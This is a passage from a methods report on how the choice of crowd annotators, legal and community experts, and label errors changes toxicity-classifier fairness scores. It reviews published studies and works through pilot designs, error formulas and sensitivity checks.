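In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared toxicity ratings from people who belonged to the group a post was about (the in-group) with ratings from people who did not (the out-group). Three in-group and three out-group annotators rated each of 6,822 posts about eight groups. All 828 annotators lived in the US. They rated how toxic a post would be to the group it was about, so in-group annotators could use their own reactions, while out-group annotators had to guess.

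In-group and out-group annotators gave different labels on 27.5% of posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it missed harm when only the in-group finds a post toxic, and amplified harm when only the out-group does. Out-group annotators missed harm more often than they amplified it in posts about Asian people, and did the reverse in posts about LGBTQ people, women and Jewish people. They also rated posts about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of error were closer to balanced.

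The direction of these differences is better evidence that the groups label posts differently than the total is. If 30% of each group would call a post toxic, majority votes of three people from each group would still disagree about 34% of the time. Chance alone could therefore produce a total of 27.5%, but it would not consistently make outsiders harsher about posts on women and more lenient about posts on Asians.

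This matters for recruiting because no single correction works for every group. A developer who told all annotators to be stricter might catch more abuse against Asians, but would also get more false alarms about posts that mention Black or LGBTQ people. The results may not carry over to real comments because a language model wrote the posts, which come from an existing dataset called *Toxigen*. In 4,302 of the 6,822 cases, another model had added an earlier comment and a reply. This context reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups.

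Dialect is a likely reason outsiders see too much harm in what Black people write. Sap and colleagues (2019) prompted some annotators to think about a tweet's dialect and its author's likely race. These annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive, even though the prompt changed only the information they had and not their identity. Goyal and colleagues point out that this method has people imagine somebody else's perspective, which is not the same as having it. But it is much cheaper than recruiting new annotators, and an evaluator can test it by giving half of the existing annotators a note about the dialect.

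Annotators' attitudes can affect their labels more than their group membership does. According to Maurer and colleagues, Sap and colleagues (2022) found that conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English as more toxic. In a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of post, these tendencies could cancel out. Conservatives' average rating would then look normal, even though their labels were too lenient about attacks on Black people and too harsh about Black people's own speech.

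### Differences in judgements of fairness

Workers' backgrounds also affect whether they think two comments deserve equal treatment. The education gap Lerner and colleagues found means that if 44% of graduates accept treating a pair of comments differently, about 38% of people whose education ended with high school do. This gap is larger than the average differences between Goyal and colleagues' pools, but these pairs were unusually contested.

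The groups mentioned in a pair affected the labels more than most traits of the people judging it. The odds of accepting different treatment were 0.68 times as high for pairs that swapped men and women as for pairs that swapped racial groups. Pairs that crossed categories, for example by replacing Catholics with women, caused the most disagreement. An evaluator who compares two worker pools must therefore give both the same pairs. Otherwise, differences caused by the mix of swaps could be mistaken for differences between the workers.

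Lerner and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict different groups' answers to the question about the average American. If each group had its own consistent view, a classifier trained on that group should predict its members' answers best, but this mostly didn't happen. For non-white workers, a classifier trained on white workers' answers had a balanced accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 55.6% for one trained on non-white workers' own answers and 50% for guessing. The smaller amount of data from non-white workers may explain part of this. "Non-white" is also a very broad category, so its members have no particular reason to agree on which comments deserve equal treatment.

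### How poorly demographics predict a label

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tried to predict individual annotators' labels from the groups they belonged to. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what a person thinks from a group's average. Maurer and colleagues report that Orlikowski and colleagues found no convincing evidence that demographic information helps, while some other researchers did find an improvement. According to Lerner and colleagues, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) greatly improved predictions of individual judgements by adding demographics.

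Maurer and colleagues' analysis is the most thorough attempt to resolve this. They used four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language, including *D3CODE*, with more than 205,000 labels from over 8,000 people. Their model included a baseline for each comment and for each annotator, the latter to distinguish strict individuals from strict groups. They then tested for effects of annotators' traits, of more than 300 features of the text, and of combinations of the two.

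Adjusting for each annotator's personal baseline helps keep one person from skewing the results for a whole group. If a study has ten women, and one of them is extremely strict and labels 500 comments, an analysis that treats her labels as independent evidence may conclude that women are strict. Several earlier studies left out this adjustment. Maurer and colleagues think this omission may explain why they found no effect of demographics alone in a dataset where Pei and Jurgens (2023) had found some.

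In that dataset and in one on hate speech, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself, but combinations did. Older annotators reacted more strongly to hateful words than younger ones. In the hate speech data, age mattered most among people with strong political views, and it had opposite effects for liberals and conservatives. In *D3CODE*, women may have rated comments with slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men did. An analysis of sex, age or politics alone could miss all of these differences.

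In the fourth dataset, the strongest predictors were whether a person thought the comment should be removed and whether they were fine with seeing it. Maurer and colleagues take this as a reason to collect attitudes towards particular comments. This finding is less informative than it seems, because someone who wants a comment removed has already nearly said that it is toxic.

Their method also pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so a trait that drops out could still have a modest effect. Only about half of the effects they found in one half of *D3CODE* reappeared in the other half, even though similar people rated the same comments in both. A single study's finding about, say, Egyptians and long comments should therefore carry little weight until somebody replicates it.

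These results are consistent with the large differences on particular comments. Suppose insiders and outsiders both label 1,000 comments. On 50 of them, such as coded insults, 70% of insiders and 30% of outsiders say "toxic". On another 50, such as friendly uses of a reclaimed slur, the percentages are reversed. On the remaining 900, the groups don't differ. The average difference between the groups is then zero, even though their majorities disagree on 100 comments.

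An annotator's group would also predict little about their labels overall. It would explain 16% of the variation on each of those 100 comments, but only about 1.6% over the whole set if annotators disagreed just as much on the other 900. The effect on a fairness test could be much larger. If all 100 comments mention gay people, and the test contains only 200 comments that do, half of the labels behind that group's score depend on whom the developer recruited.

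### A pilot test

An evaluator can run a pilot to find out whether annotators' country or identity would change the labels for a particular deployment, which cannot be determined from these studies alone. The pilot has to be designed to distinguish real differences between groups of annotators from chance variation.

The main sample of comments should come at random from the text that the classifier will process. Half should mention the groups that the fairness test covers and half should not, because labels that shift equally for all comments do less damage to a comparison between groups. About 200 comments is a reasonable start. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2019) analysed 5,665 ratings of 1,133 comments and found that people agree more at the two ends of a hate scale than in the middle, so borderline comments are the most likely to reveal a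 difference. The evaluator can add some of these, along with local slang and reclaimed slurs, but should analyse them separately because they would exaggerate how often the groups of raters disagree in ordinary use.

One group of annotators should resemble the workers who made the existing labels. The other should consist of the people whose judgement the labels are meant to represent, such as a Kenyan newspaper's readers or, for decisions about bans, people trained in the platform's policy. Both groups should be recruited through the same platform and see the same instructions, to avoid the problem with the Singaporean labels. The identity categories that matter also depend on the place. Davani and colleagues did not analyse caste, for example, which could matter a great deal in India. They also avoided asking about sexual orientation, and they note that collecting data on non-binary gender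 isn't safe in many countries. There, working with a local community organisation may be better than using a questionnaire.

**Number of annotators.** The number of people matters more than the number of labels. Suppose each group supplies 2,000 labels, and people label 40% of comments toxic on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. If ten people per group label all 200 comments, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about ±14 points. If 100 people per group label 20 comments each, it falls to about ±5 points.

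Identifying which comments divide the groups takes far more people per comment. If 60% of one group and 30% of the other find a comment toxic, an evaluator needs about 40 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 20 comments at that level would produce one false alarm on average even if the groups didn't differ at all. A stricter threshold that corrects for this raises the requirement to about 80 people from each group.

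It is therefore cheaper to work in two stages. Ten people per group first label all 200 comments, and 80 people per group then label the 20 with the largest differences between groups. The second stage must use new people and ignore the first set of labels, because some of the 20 comments will have shown large differences only through the chance selection of annotators.

The evaluator should calculate the average difference between the two annotator groups' labels, separately for comments that mention each identity group and for all other comments. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the evaluator should also count the comments on which the two annotator groups' majorities disagree and note which majority called each one toxic.

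To check whether two groups of annotators disagree more than chance would explain, the evaluator can randomly reassign the annotators to two groups, recount the comments on which the groups disagree, and repeat this a thousand times. If the real groups disagree on 40 comments and fewer than 5% of the random groupings reach 40, chance is an unlikely explanation. Each annotator's labels have to stay together in the shuffle. Lee and colleagues shuffled individual labels, which scatters the answers of unusually strict or lenient people across both groups and can make a real grouping look more exceptional than it is.

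A pilot that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. If the groups differ by 2 points with a margin of error of ±5, the true difference could be as large as 7 points. Before collecting labels, the evaluator should decide what difference would be too large to accept and recruit enough people to rule it out.

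## Calculating how label differences change a fairness score

If a pilot shows that the crowd's labels differ from the reference judgement, the evaluator can calculate how the differences change the fairness score. The effect depends more on which comments are mislabelled than on how many. In the example below, 100 wrong labels completely hide a large gap, while 100 wrong labels on other comments would hardly change it.

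### Wrong labels that hide a gap

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 comments that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B. By the reference judgement, 100 comments in each group are toxic, and the classifier flags 90 of the 100 in each group. It also wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless comments that mention A (5%) and 135 of the 900 that mention B (15%). The gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points.

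The crowd workers label every comment about A correctly, but they call 100 of those 135 harmless comments about B toxic.

| | A | B, reference judgement | B, crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged | 90 | 90 | 190 |
| Toxic, not flagged | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-toxic, flagged | 45 | 135 | 35 |
| Non-toxic, not flagged | 855 | 765 | 765 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 15% | 4.4% |
| Share of toxic comments caught | 90% | 90% | 95% |

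The classifier still flags three times as many harmless comments about B as about A, but the crowd's labels make it look slightly better on comments about B by both measures.

This could easily happen if the developer trained the classifier on labels from the same worker pool, because it would have learned the workers' mistakes.

Careless mistakes, by contrast, would barely change the gap between A and B. If the workers got 10% of all labels wrong at random, they would again mislabel 100 comments about B, along with 100 about A. The measured false positive rates would be about 6.0% for A and 15.9% for B, so the gap would shrink from 10 points to 9.9.

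Random errors can distort other measures more. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped up to 30% of the labels in several test sets, including Civil Comments, without changing the classifier. In every dataset, calibration error, the mismatch between a classifier's predicted probabilities and how often its predictions come true, changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. Adebayo and colleagues explain that a few flips matter more in a small group. But they flipped the same share of labels everywhere, so group size should mainly affect how much the result varies by chance. Other differences between the groups may have contributed.

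### The general formula

To calculate the measured false positive rate for one group, the evaluator needs four counts based on the reference judgement:

- F, the harmless comments that the classifier flags
- U, the harmless comments that it leaves alone
- T, the toxic comments that it flags
- M, the toxic comments that it misses

The evaluator also needs four label error rates. Let a₁ be the share of flagged harmless comments that the crowd calls toxic, and a₀ the same share for unflagged harmless comments. Let m₁ be the share of flagged toxic comments that the crowd calls non-toxic, and m₀ the same share for unflagged toxic comments. Then

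measured false positive rate = [F(1 − a₁) + T·m₁] / [F(1 − a₁) + T·m₁ + U(1 − a₀) + M·m₀]

The numerator is the number of flagged comments that the crowd labels non-toxic, and the denominator is the total number of comments that the crowd labels non-toxic. For B in the example, a₁ is 100/135 and the other error rates are zero, which gives 35/800. The measured gap is the difference between the two groups' results.

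If the targeted group's judgement is the reference, the two kinds of error correspond to what Suvarna and colleagues call amplified harm (a) and missed harm (m). The balance between the two varies by group, so one group's error rates can't simply be reused for another.

### Wrong labels that create a gap

The crowd's errors are independent of the classifier's if, among comments with the same true label, workers are equally likely to mislabel those the classifier flags and those it doesn't. The formula then has a₁ = a₀ and m₁ = m₀. Whether such errors are harmless, or at least cancel out between groups, depends on the kind of error.

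Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments in both groups, but the crowd calls 20% of the harmless comments about B toxic. This removes 9 of the 45 wrongly flagged comments and 180 of the 900 harmless ones, so the measured false positive rate is 36 of 720, which is still 5%. But by the crowd's labels, the classifier catches only 99 of 280 toxic comments about B, or 35%, when it really catches 90%. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that it fails to protect group B from abuse.

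Toxic comments that the crowd overlooks change the measured false positive rate, because the test counts a false positive whenever the classifier correctly flags one of them. If the crowd overlooks half of the 100 toxic comments about B, the measured rate for B rises from 5% to 9.5% (90 of 950).

A false gap can appear even if the crowd makes the same mistakes equally often in both groups of comments. Suppose 28% of comments about gay people and 8% of other comments are toxic, roughly the shares in Civil Comments, and the crowd overlooks a quarter of the toxic comments in each group.

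| Per 1,000 comments | Other comments | Comments about gay people |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 280 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 46 of 920 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| Toxic comments the crowd overlooks | 20 | 70 |
| Overlooked comments that the classifier flags | 18 | 63 |
| Measured false positive rate | 64 of 940 (6.8%) | 99 of 790 (12.5%) |

The classifier and the crowd treat the two groups identically, yet the test shows a gap of 5.7 points. A developer who tried to close this gap by making the classifier more lenient towards comments about gay people would let more homophobic abuse through.

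Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derived the size of this distortion for medical tests that researchers compare with an imperfect reference test. For toxicity, their result becomes

increase in false positive rate = toxic share × m × (share of toxic comments caught − true false positive rate) / share labelled non-toxic

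For comments about gay people, this is 0.28 × 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.05) / 0.79, or 7.5 points. The formula includes the toxic share because the crowd can overlook more abuse when a group attracts more of it.

A useful test can look better than it is if it shares errors with the reference test it is compared against, but not if the two tests' errors are independent. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) examines a rapid COVID test that seemed to miss 15.4% of infected people when compared with a laboratory PCR test. If the PCR test misses 10% of infected people and never gives a false alarm, the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%. Very few people who tested negative on the PCR test tested positive on the rapid test, so the rapid test must also have missed most of the infections that the PCR test missed.

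### Evidence from medical images

Medical imaging offers unusually direct evidence because researchers often have both expert labels and cheaper, less accurate ones. The following three studies score software that outlines objects in images by how closely its outline matches a reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tested a model that outlines breast tumours. When they scored it against experts' outlines, its average scores for different age groups differed by up to 0.040. When they scored it against machine-made outlines, which were less accurate for younger patients, the gap was 0.056, or 40% larger, so the flawed labels exaggerated the model's unfairness. Training on the machine-made outlines also made the real unfairness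 worse, as a model trained on them had a gap of 0.066 when scored against the experts' outlines.

*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) reports the opposite distortion in neck scans. Its machine-made outlines came from a model trained on some of the same expert labels as the model under test, so the two models tended to make the same mistakes. Scoring against the machine-made outlines instead of the experts' raised the average score from 89.7 to 97.3 out of 100 and shrank the gap between age groups from 2.7 points to 0.6.

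However, the number of statistically significant differences between groups rose from 0 to 11 out of 63 tests. Scores within each group had become about a quarter as spread out, which made even a tiny gap detectable. Juni and colleagues used only 76 scans for this comparison, and they consider the gap clinically negligible under either set of labels. They advise reporting the size of a gap as well as its significance, which would also prevent misunderstandings in toxicity testing.

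In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted the labels for face photographs. As they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap measured against clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. A developer with only the corrupted labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

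The sizes of these effects may not carry over to toxicity labels, because drawing an outline is a different task from judging an insult, and these labels came from software or deliberate corruption, not from crowd workers. But the formula above shows how the same kinds of distortion can arise in a toxicity test.

### When people disagree about the right label

The examples so far assume that every comment has one correct label. If the reference judgement is the opinion of a site's readers, some readers will disagree with any decision the classifier makes. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calculated how much this disagreement matters for Jigsaw's toxicity data.

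They first separated real disagreement from inconsistency, using 100,696 ratings from workers who had seen the same comment more than once. If a worker gives something other than their usual answer with probability p, two of their ratings will differ with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

For comments with a toxicity fraction of around 0.6, repeated ratings differed 29.1% of the time, so p is about 17.6%. If six of ten workers again call the comment about gay marriage toxic, the estimated share of people who consistently see it as toxic is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. Removing the inconsistency makes the majority somewhat larger, but about a third of people still disagree.

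Gordon and colleagues then scored a classifier against each person's stable opinion instead of the majority vote.

| | Against majority votes | Against individual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Share of "toxic" labels that the classifier matches | 82.7% | 49.9% |
| Share of its flags that the labels support | 52.7% | 51.4% |

Better training could hardly have prevented this drop. Even a hypothetical classifier that always predicted the majority vote would have an AUC of only 0.734 and would match 49.4% of the "toxic" opinions, because the rest belong to people whom the majority outvoted. The exact ceiling is uncertain, since a second way of estimating inconsistency gives an AUC of 0.806, but both figures are far below the perfect score this classifier would get against majority votes.

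This study didn't compare comments about different groups. But if people disagree more about comments that mention one group, any classifier's labels will conflict with more people's opinions about those comments, and a test based on majority votes won't show this.

Disputed comments can also lower a group's score against majority votes. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained classifiers on posts that annotators had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. A standard classifier was right about 80% of the time on posts where annotators agreed, but only about 58% of the time where they disagreed. Suppose annotators dispute 20% of the comments about one group and 50% of those about another. At these accuracies, the classifier would score 75.6% for the first group and 69% for the second. Some of this 6.6-point gap might come from the labels,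 because a majority vote on a disputed post is unreliable.

Training on the full spread of votes left the drop at 22 points, and a model that predicted each annotator's answer separately increased it to 28. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers need to address the problem when they design the annotation task, not afterwards.

The choice of annotators can change the score too. In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), classifiers caught 46–47% of the comments that men had labelled toxic, but 42–43% of those that women had. This was true whether the classifiers had learned from men's or women's labels. Balayn and Bozzon point out that both of their classifiers would have appeared unbiased if their test set had been labelled only by people who usually side with the majority.

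### The effect on fairness pairs

Dorner and colleagues' ordinary classifier treated the two comments alike in about 323 of the 394 fairness pairs, for a score of 82%. Suppose a second worker pool judges the same pairs and rejects 40 of them, including 10 that the classifier treated alike. The new score is

(323 − 10) / (394 − 40) = 313 / 354 = 88%

The classifier seems six points fairer, although nobody has changed it.

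If the second pool's rejections were unrelated to the classifier's behaviour, about 33 of the 40 rejected pairs would be ones it treated alike, and the score would stay at 82%. But a good classifier should treat "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, and attentive workers should reject that pair. The rejected pairs may therefore include many of the classifier's supposed failures. The score could be anywhere from 80% to 91%, depending on which 40 pairs the second pool rejects.

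The second pool could also accept some of the 106 pairs in the full test set that the first pool rejected. If it accepts 40 of them and keeps all the original fairness pairs, and the classifier treats both members alike in 20 of the 40 new pairs, the score falls to 343 of 434, or 79%.

Comparisons between classifiers are more robust because both are tested on the same pairs. Dorner and colleagues' fairer classifier treated about 380 pairs alike, 57 more than the ordinary one. The second pool could remove this difference by rejecting pairs only if it rejected at least 57 that only the fairer classifier had treated alike. The finding that the fairer classifier was more consistent is therefore much more robust than the score of 82%.

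### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a gap in a small test set may be due to chance. For false positive rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ non-toxic comments, the usual 95% margin of error for the gap is

± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 200 non-toxic comments per group and rates of 5% and 10%, the gap is 5 points, plus or minus about 5, so the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to about 10 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,320 non-toxic comments per group.

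Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) warn in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that measures that summarize differences across many groups can also be statistically biased. Suppose a classifier's actual false positive rate is 10% for each of eight groups, and the test has 200 separate non-toxic comments for each group. By chance alone, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates would average about 6 percentage points.

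The margin of error doesn't account for wrong labels. In the first example, the crowd's labels put B's false positive rate 0.6 points below A's, with a margin of about 2 points, but B's true rate is 10 points higher. Adding more comments labeled by the same pool would narrow the margin without correcting this error.

### How many labels would have to change?

An evaluator who doesn't know the label error rates can still work out how many wrong labels would reverse the conclusion about fairness. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Researchers test such software against arrest records, which leave out anyone who reoffends without being arrested. If the police overlook more crimes by white people than by Black people, the labels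 are wrong more often for white people.

COMPAS, a commercial program of this type, had passed a test of whether Black and white defendants with the same risk score were rearrested equally often. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that 20 uncaught white reoffenders would be enough to make it fail. This is a worst case, since all 20 would need a risk score of 8 out of 10. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, the number rose to 30.

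Label errors can also reverse a failing result. On data from Pennsylvania, another risk score clearly failed the test, but it could have passed if 6.9% of the white people who reoffended had escaped arrest. Measures that don't use a threshold, such as AUC, are also affected. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, but if 5% of them reoffended without being caught, the true value could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76.

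Some fairness measures are more sensitive to label errors than others. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several measures and types of error, and applied it to 14 standard fairness datasets. Measures based on the share of positive predictions that are correct were the most fragile, followed by those based on false positive and false negative rates. The most robust measure compared how often a classifier gives each group a positive prediction, which doesn't involve the true labels.

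In the first example, the classifier flags 13.5% of the comments about A and 22.5% of those about B, and labelling mistakes can't hide this difference. The difference doesn't prove that the classifier is unfair, because B could attract more abuse. According to the crowd's labels, B does attract more, which would make the difference look justified. An evaluator should treat a large difference in flagging rates as a reason to check the labels.

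To run a sensitivity check on this example, the evaluator first decides on the largest acceptable gap, say 3 points. By the crowd's labels, the classifier passes, with rates of 5% for A and 4.4% for B. It would fail if the rate for B rose above 8%. The quickest way to get there is to change "toxic" labels on flagged comments about B to "non-toxic". Each change adds one comment to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so after k changes the rate is

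(35 + k) / (800 + k)

This exceeds 8% when k reaches 32. The verdict therefore holds only if fewer than 32 of the 190 flagged "toxic" comments about B are harmless. With sampling error included, 13 wrong labels would be enough to bring a gap of more than 3 points within the margin of error.

The evaluator then has to judge whether that many errors are plausible. In this example, if the wrong "toxic" labels were distributed at random, the effect would be close to the worst case, because the classifier flagged 95% of the comments about B that the crowd called toxic. About 34 wrong labels out of 200, or 17%, would reverse the verdict. If qualified people in a pilot rejected a quarter of the crowd's "toxic" labels for B, that would be a strong reason not to rely on the verdict.

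If the evaluator can estimate from the pilot how many labels are wrong, they can also put limits on the actual false positive rate without knowing which labels are wrong. Suppose 100 of the 200 "toxic" labels for B are wrong and all the other labels are right. The classifier left only 10 of those 200 comments unflagged, so it must have flagged at least 90 of the 100 harmless ones. The actual false positive rate is between 125 and 135 out of 900, or 13.9% to 15%. This is enough to reject the classifier, even before the evaluator uses an expert sample to correct the score.

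The same check works for a classifier that fails. Suppose the crowd's labels had given B a rate of 135 in 900, or 15%. The rate would fall to 8% if the crowd had missed about 77 toxic comments and the classifier had flagged 90% of them. Missing that many, or 8.6% of the comments labelled non-toxic, might be plausible for coded insults that outsiders don't recognise, but is much less plausible for ordinary comments.

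Fawkes and colleagues provide software and a website for more complicated cases, such as wrong labels combined with comments missing from the test set. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, because an unrealistic assumption can make the limits misleadingly narrow. For a false positive rate gap, the labels of flagged comments usually matter most, so experts in this example could start by relabelling the 360 flagged comments instead of all 2,000.

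## Recruiting domain experts and checking their labels

A sensitivity check shows how many wrong labels would change a fairness verdict, but the evaluator needs domain experts to find out how many labels are wrong. Domain experts are people whose training, profession or lived experience bears on the decision, such as a criminal lawyer, a platform's moderator, a scholar of prejudice or an outreach worker from the neighbourhood under discussion. These people might label the same post differently, so "labelled by experts" tells readers little unless the evaluator specifies which kind of expert.

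### Activists and community experts

Studies have found experts to be stricter than lay people in some cases and more lenient in others, so an evaluator can't correct crowd labels with a simple adjustment.

Waseem (2016) compared labels from feminist and antiracist activists with those from crowd workers, and found that the crowd workers were more likely to label tweets as hateful. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes this disagreement as systematic. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) cites Waseem's finding that classifiers trained on expert labels outperformed those trained on amateur labels. Such a result depends on whose labels the researcher uses to evaluate the classifiers.

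In Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, experts saw more harm in tweets than other annotators did. The researchers collected 1,851 tweets with images from young people connected to gangs in Chicago. Through a local violence prevention organisation, they hired two African American community experts, an outreach worker and a community member. They gave the experts no definitions because they wanted to learn how people from the community read the posts. Two social work students labelled the same tweets after training that included a week of observing users' profiles and 100 practice posts. The table shows the share of tweets to which each person gave each label.

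| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Community expert 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Community expert 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The two groups differed mainly on aggression. In 95% of their disagreements about it, the community experts saw aggression and the students did not. Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The groups disagreed on about 42% of tweets that showed a gesture, compared with 19% of all tweets. In interviews, the community experts explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign expresses affiliation, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. Nothing in the students' labels indicated that gestures mattered, and Patton and colleagues argue that adding more non-experts would probably not have revealed this.

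The community experts were not stricter about everything. When the groups disagreed about whether to label a tweet showing a joint as substance use, it was nearly always the students who applied the label.

Nobody checked whether the "aggressive" tweets led to violence, so the study can't show who was right. Patton and colleagues suggest that the community experts may have chosen "aggressive" when in doubt, because missing a threat could get someone they know killed. The students may have been reluctant to apply a label that fits a racist stereotype. If so, the labels depend on which mistake each group thought was worse, as well as on knowledge of the neighbourhood. Labelling doubtful tweets "aggressive" makes sense if the label leads to a visit from an outreach worker, but it could do serious harm if the label goes to the police. The researchers mention that more than 100 young Black men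 in New York City were arrested after gestures on Facebook were misread, and that some of them were not involved in the crime.

With only two people in each group, some of the difference may also come from the individuals themselves. The comparison was with trained students, and crowd workers given a short definition might have missed even more.

### What "accuracy" means when experts set the standard

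Researchers often call a crowd worker's agreement with expert labels "accuracy". *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way in its study of misogynistic tweets. Two of the researchers labelled 14,000 tweets aimed at public figures who had agreed to take part, and a colleague who specialises in anti-discrimination and media law settled their disagreements. The final set had 50 tweets that this team considered hateful and 90 that it did not.

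The researchers then recruited 109 American workers on Mechanical Turk. Each labelled 15 tweets as hateful or not, and then 15 others using five categories of hate speech plus "not hate speech". In both rounds, a worker's label counted as accurate if it matched the experts' on whether the tweet was hateful, even if the category differed.

| Workers' politics | Accuracy, yes or no | Accuracy, five categories | Tweets called hateful, five categories |
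|---|---|---|---|
| Left (39 workers) | 70.3% | 68.7% | 45.4% |
| Centre (23 workers) | 57.5% | 52.5% | 62.1% |
| Right (47 workers) | 62.6% | 53.6% | 68.1% |

As a baseline, someone who called every tweet "not hateful" without reading it would be about 64% accurate, because the experts put 90 of the 140 tweets in that class. That is more accurate than the average worker in the centre or on the right. Part of the left-leaning workers' advantage may therefore come from calling fewer tweets hateful. They may also have shared more of the research team's values. The study can't separate these explanations from better judgement. Hettiachchi and colleagues also acknowledge that their expert labels are not ground truth.

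Workers who scored higher on benevolent sexism, a patronising protectiveness towards women, agreed less with the experts (a correlation of −0.47) and called more tweets hateful (+0.48). They may have been quicker to see women as needing protection. Some may also have agreed with the questionnaire's statements regardless of their content, which Kay found to be common on Mechanical Turk.

The answer options affected the labels about as much as politics did. In the yes-or-no round, workers called a tweet hateful in 28% of cases where the experts had not. When workers could choose from five categories of hate speech, that figure rose to 50%. They also caught more of the tweets that the experts considered hateful, 75% instead of 50%. The round with categories always came second, so practice or tiredness may have contributed, but offering five hateful options and only one non-hateful option probably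 encourages people to find hate. An evaluator who compares experts with a crowd should give both groups the same options.

When a worker and a specialist in vilification law disagree about whether a tweet breaks that law, the worker is probably wrong. But if the labels are meant to reflect how ordinary readers judge the tweet, the disagreement may only mean that the specialist's reading is unusual.

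### How many toxic comments break a law or a policy?

Most comments that a crowd calls toxic are legal. For *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues recruited ten law students, on average two years into their degree, to check posts from five existing datasets against eleven definitions of hate speech. The definitions came from Canada's Criminal Code, the human rights codes of four Canadian provinces and territories, and the policies of five social media platforms. At least three students judged each post, and the majority decided whether it met at least one definition.

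| Dataset | Posts checked | Toxic or hateful by the original labels | Violations, according to the law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 418 | 418 | 10 |
| SBIC | 20 | 9 | 2 |
| HateXplain | 20 | 8 | 10 |
| Implicit Hate Speech | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| CounterContext | 10 | 7 | 0 |

The students marked another 17 of the Civil Comments posts as unclear. Even if all 17 were violations, 391 of the 418 "toxic" comments would still fit none of the eleven definitions. These aren't labeling mistakes, because nobody had asked the crowd workers about the law. But an evaluator who used their labels to decide what a platform must remove would be wrong about more than nine in ten of the "toxic" comments.

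This could turn a perfect fairness score into a very poor one. Suppose a classifier reproduces the crowd's labels exactly, so its false positive rate is zero for every group. On Civil Comments, it would flag about 28% of comments about gay people and 8% of other comments. Suppose also that one in 40 flagged comments is a violation, roughly the share the students found, and that no unflagged comment is. By the students' standard, the false positive rate is then 27.5% for comments about gay people and 7.8% for the rest, a gap of almost 20 percentage points. Violations may be more common among the flagged comments about gay people, because these are more likely to attack a protected group. But even if one in five of them were a violation, the gap would be about 16 points.

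In one post from the Implicit Hate Speech dataset, the writer asks how anyone can give a loan to "someone who can be deported at will". The dataset's creators labelled the post hateful. Luo and colleagues call it discriminatory but not hate speech, because they read the law as requiring a direct insult, humiliation or dehumanising comparison. Legal definitions aren't always narrower than a dataset's, though. In the HateXplain sample, the students found ten violations, compared with eight under the original labels, but 20 posts are too few to say much about the whole dataset.

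The students' "violation" label also covers several reference judgements, from criminal law to platform policies, and the policies protect different groups. Some protect veterans or people with a serious disease, for example. An evaluator concerned with one decision should use only the definition that governs it.

### When legal experts disagree

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined only whether posts were prosecutable. The researchers took 100 posts that crowd workers had labelled hateful from *HatEval*, a dataset about immigrants and women. A doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate in European law each judged every post under Greek, Italian and UK law. The researchers graded each post by how many of the three considered it prosecutable, rather than by majority vote.

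| Experts who considered the post prosecutable | Greek law | Italian law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ("prosecutable") | 4 | 9 | 8 |
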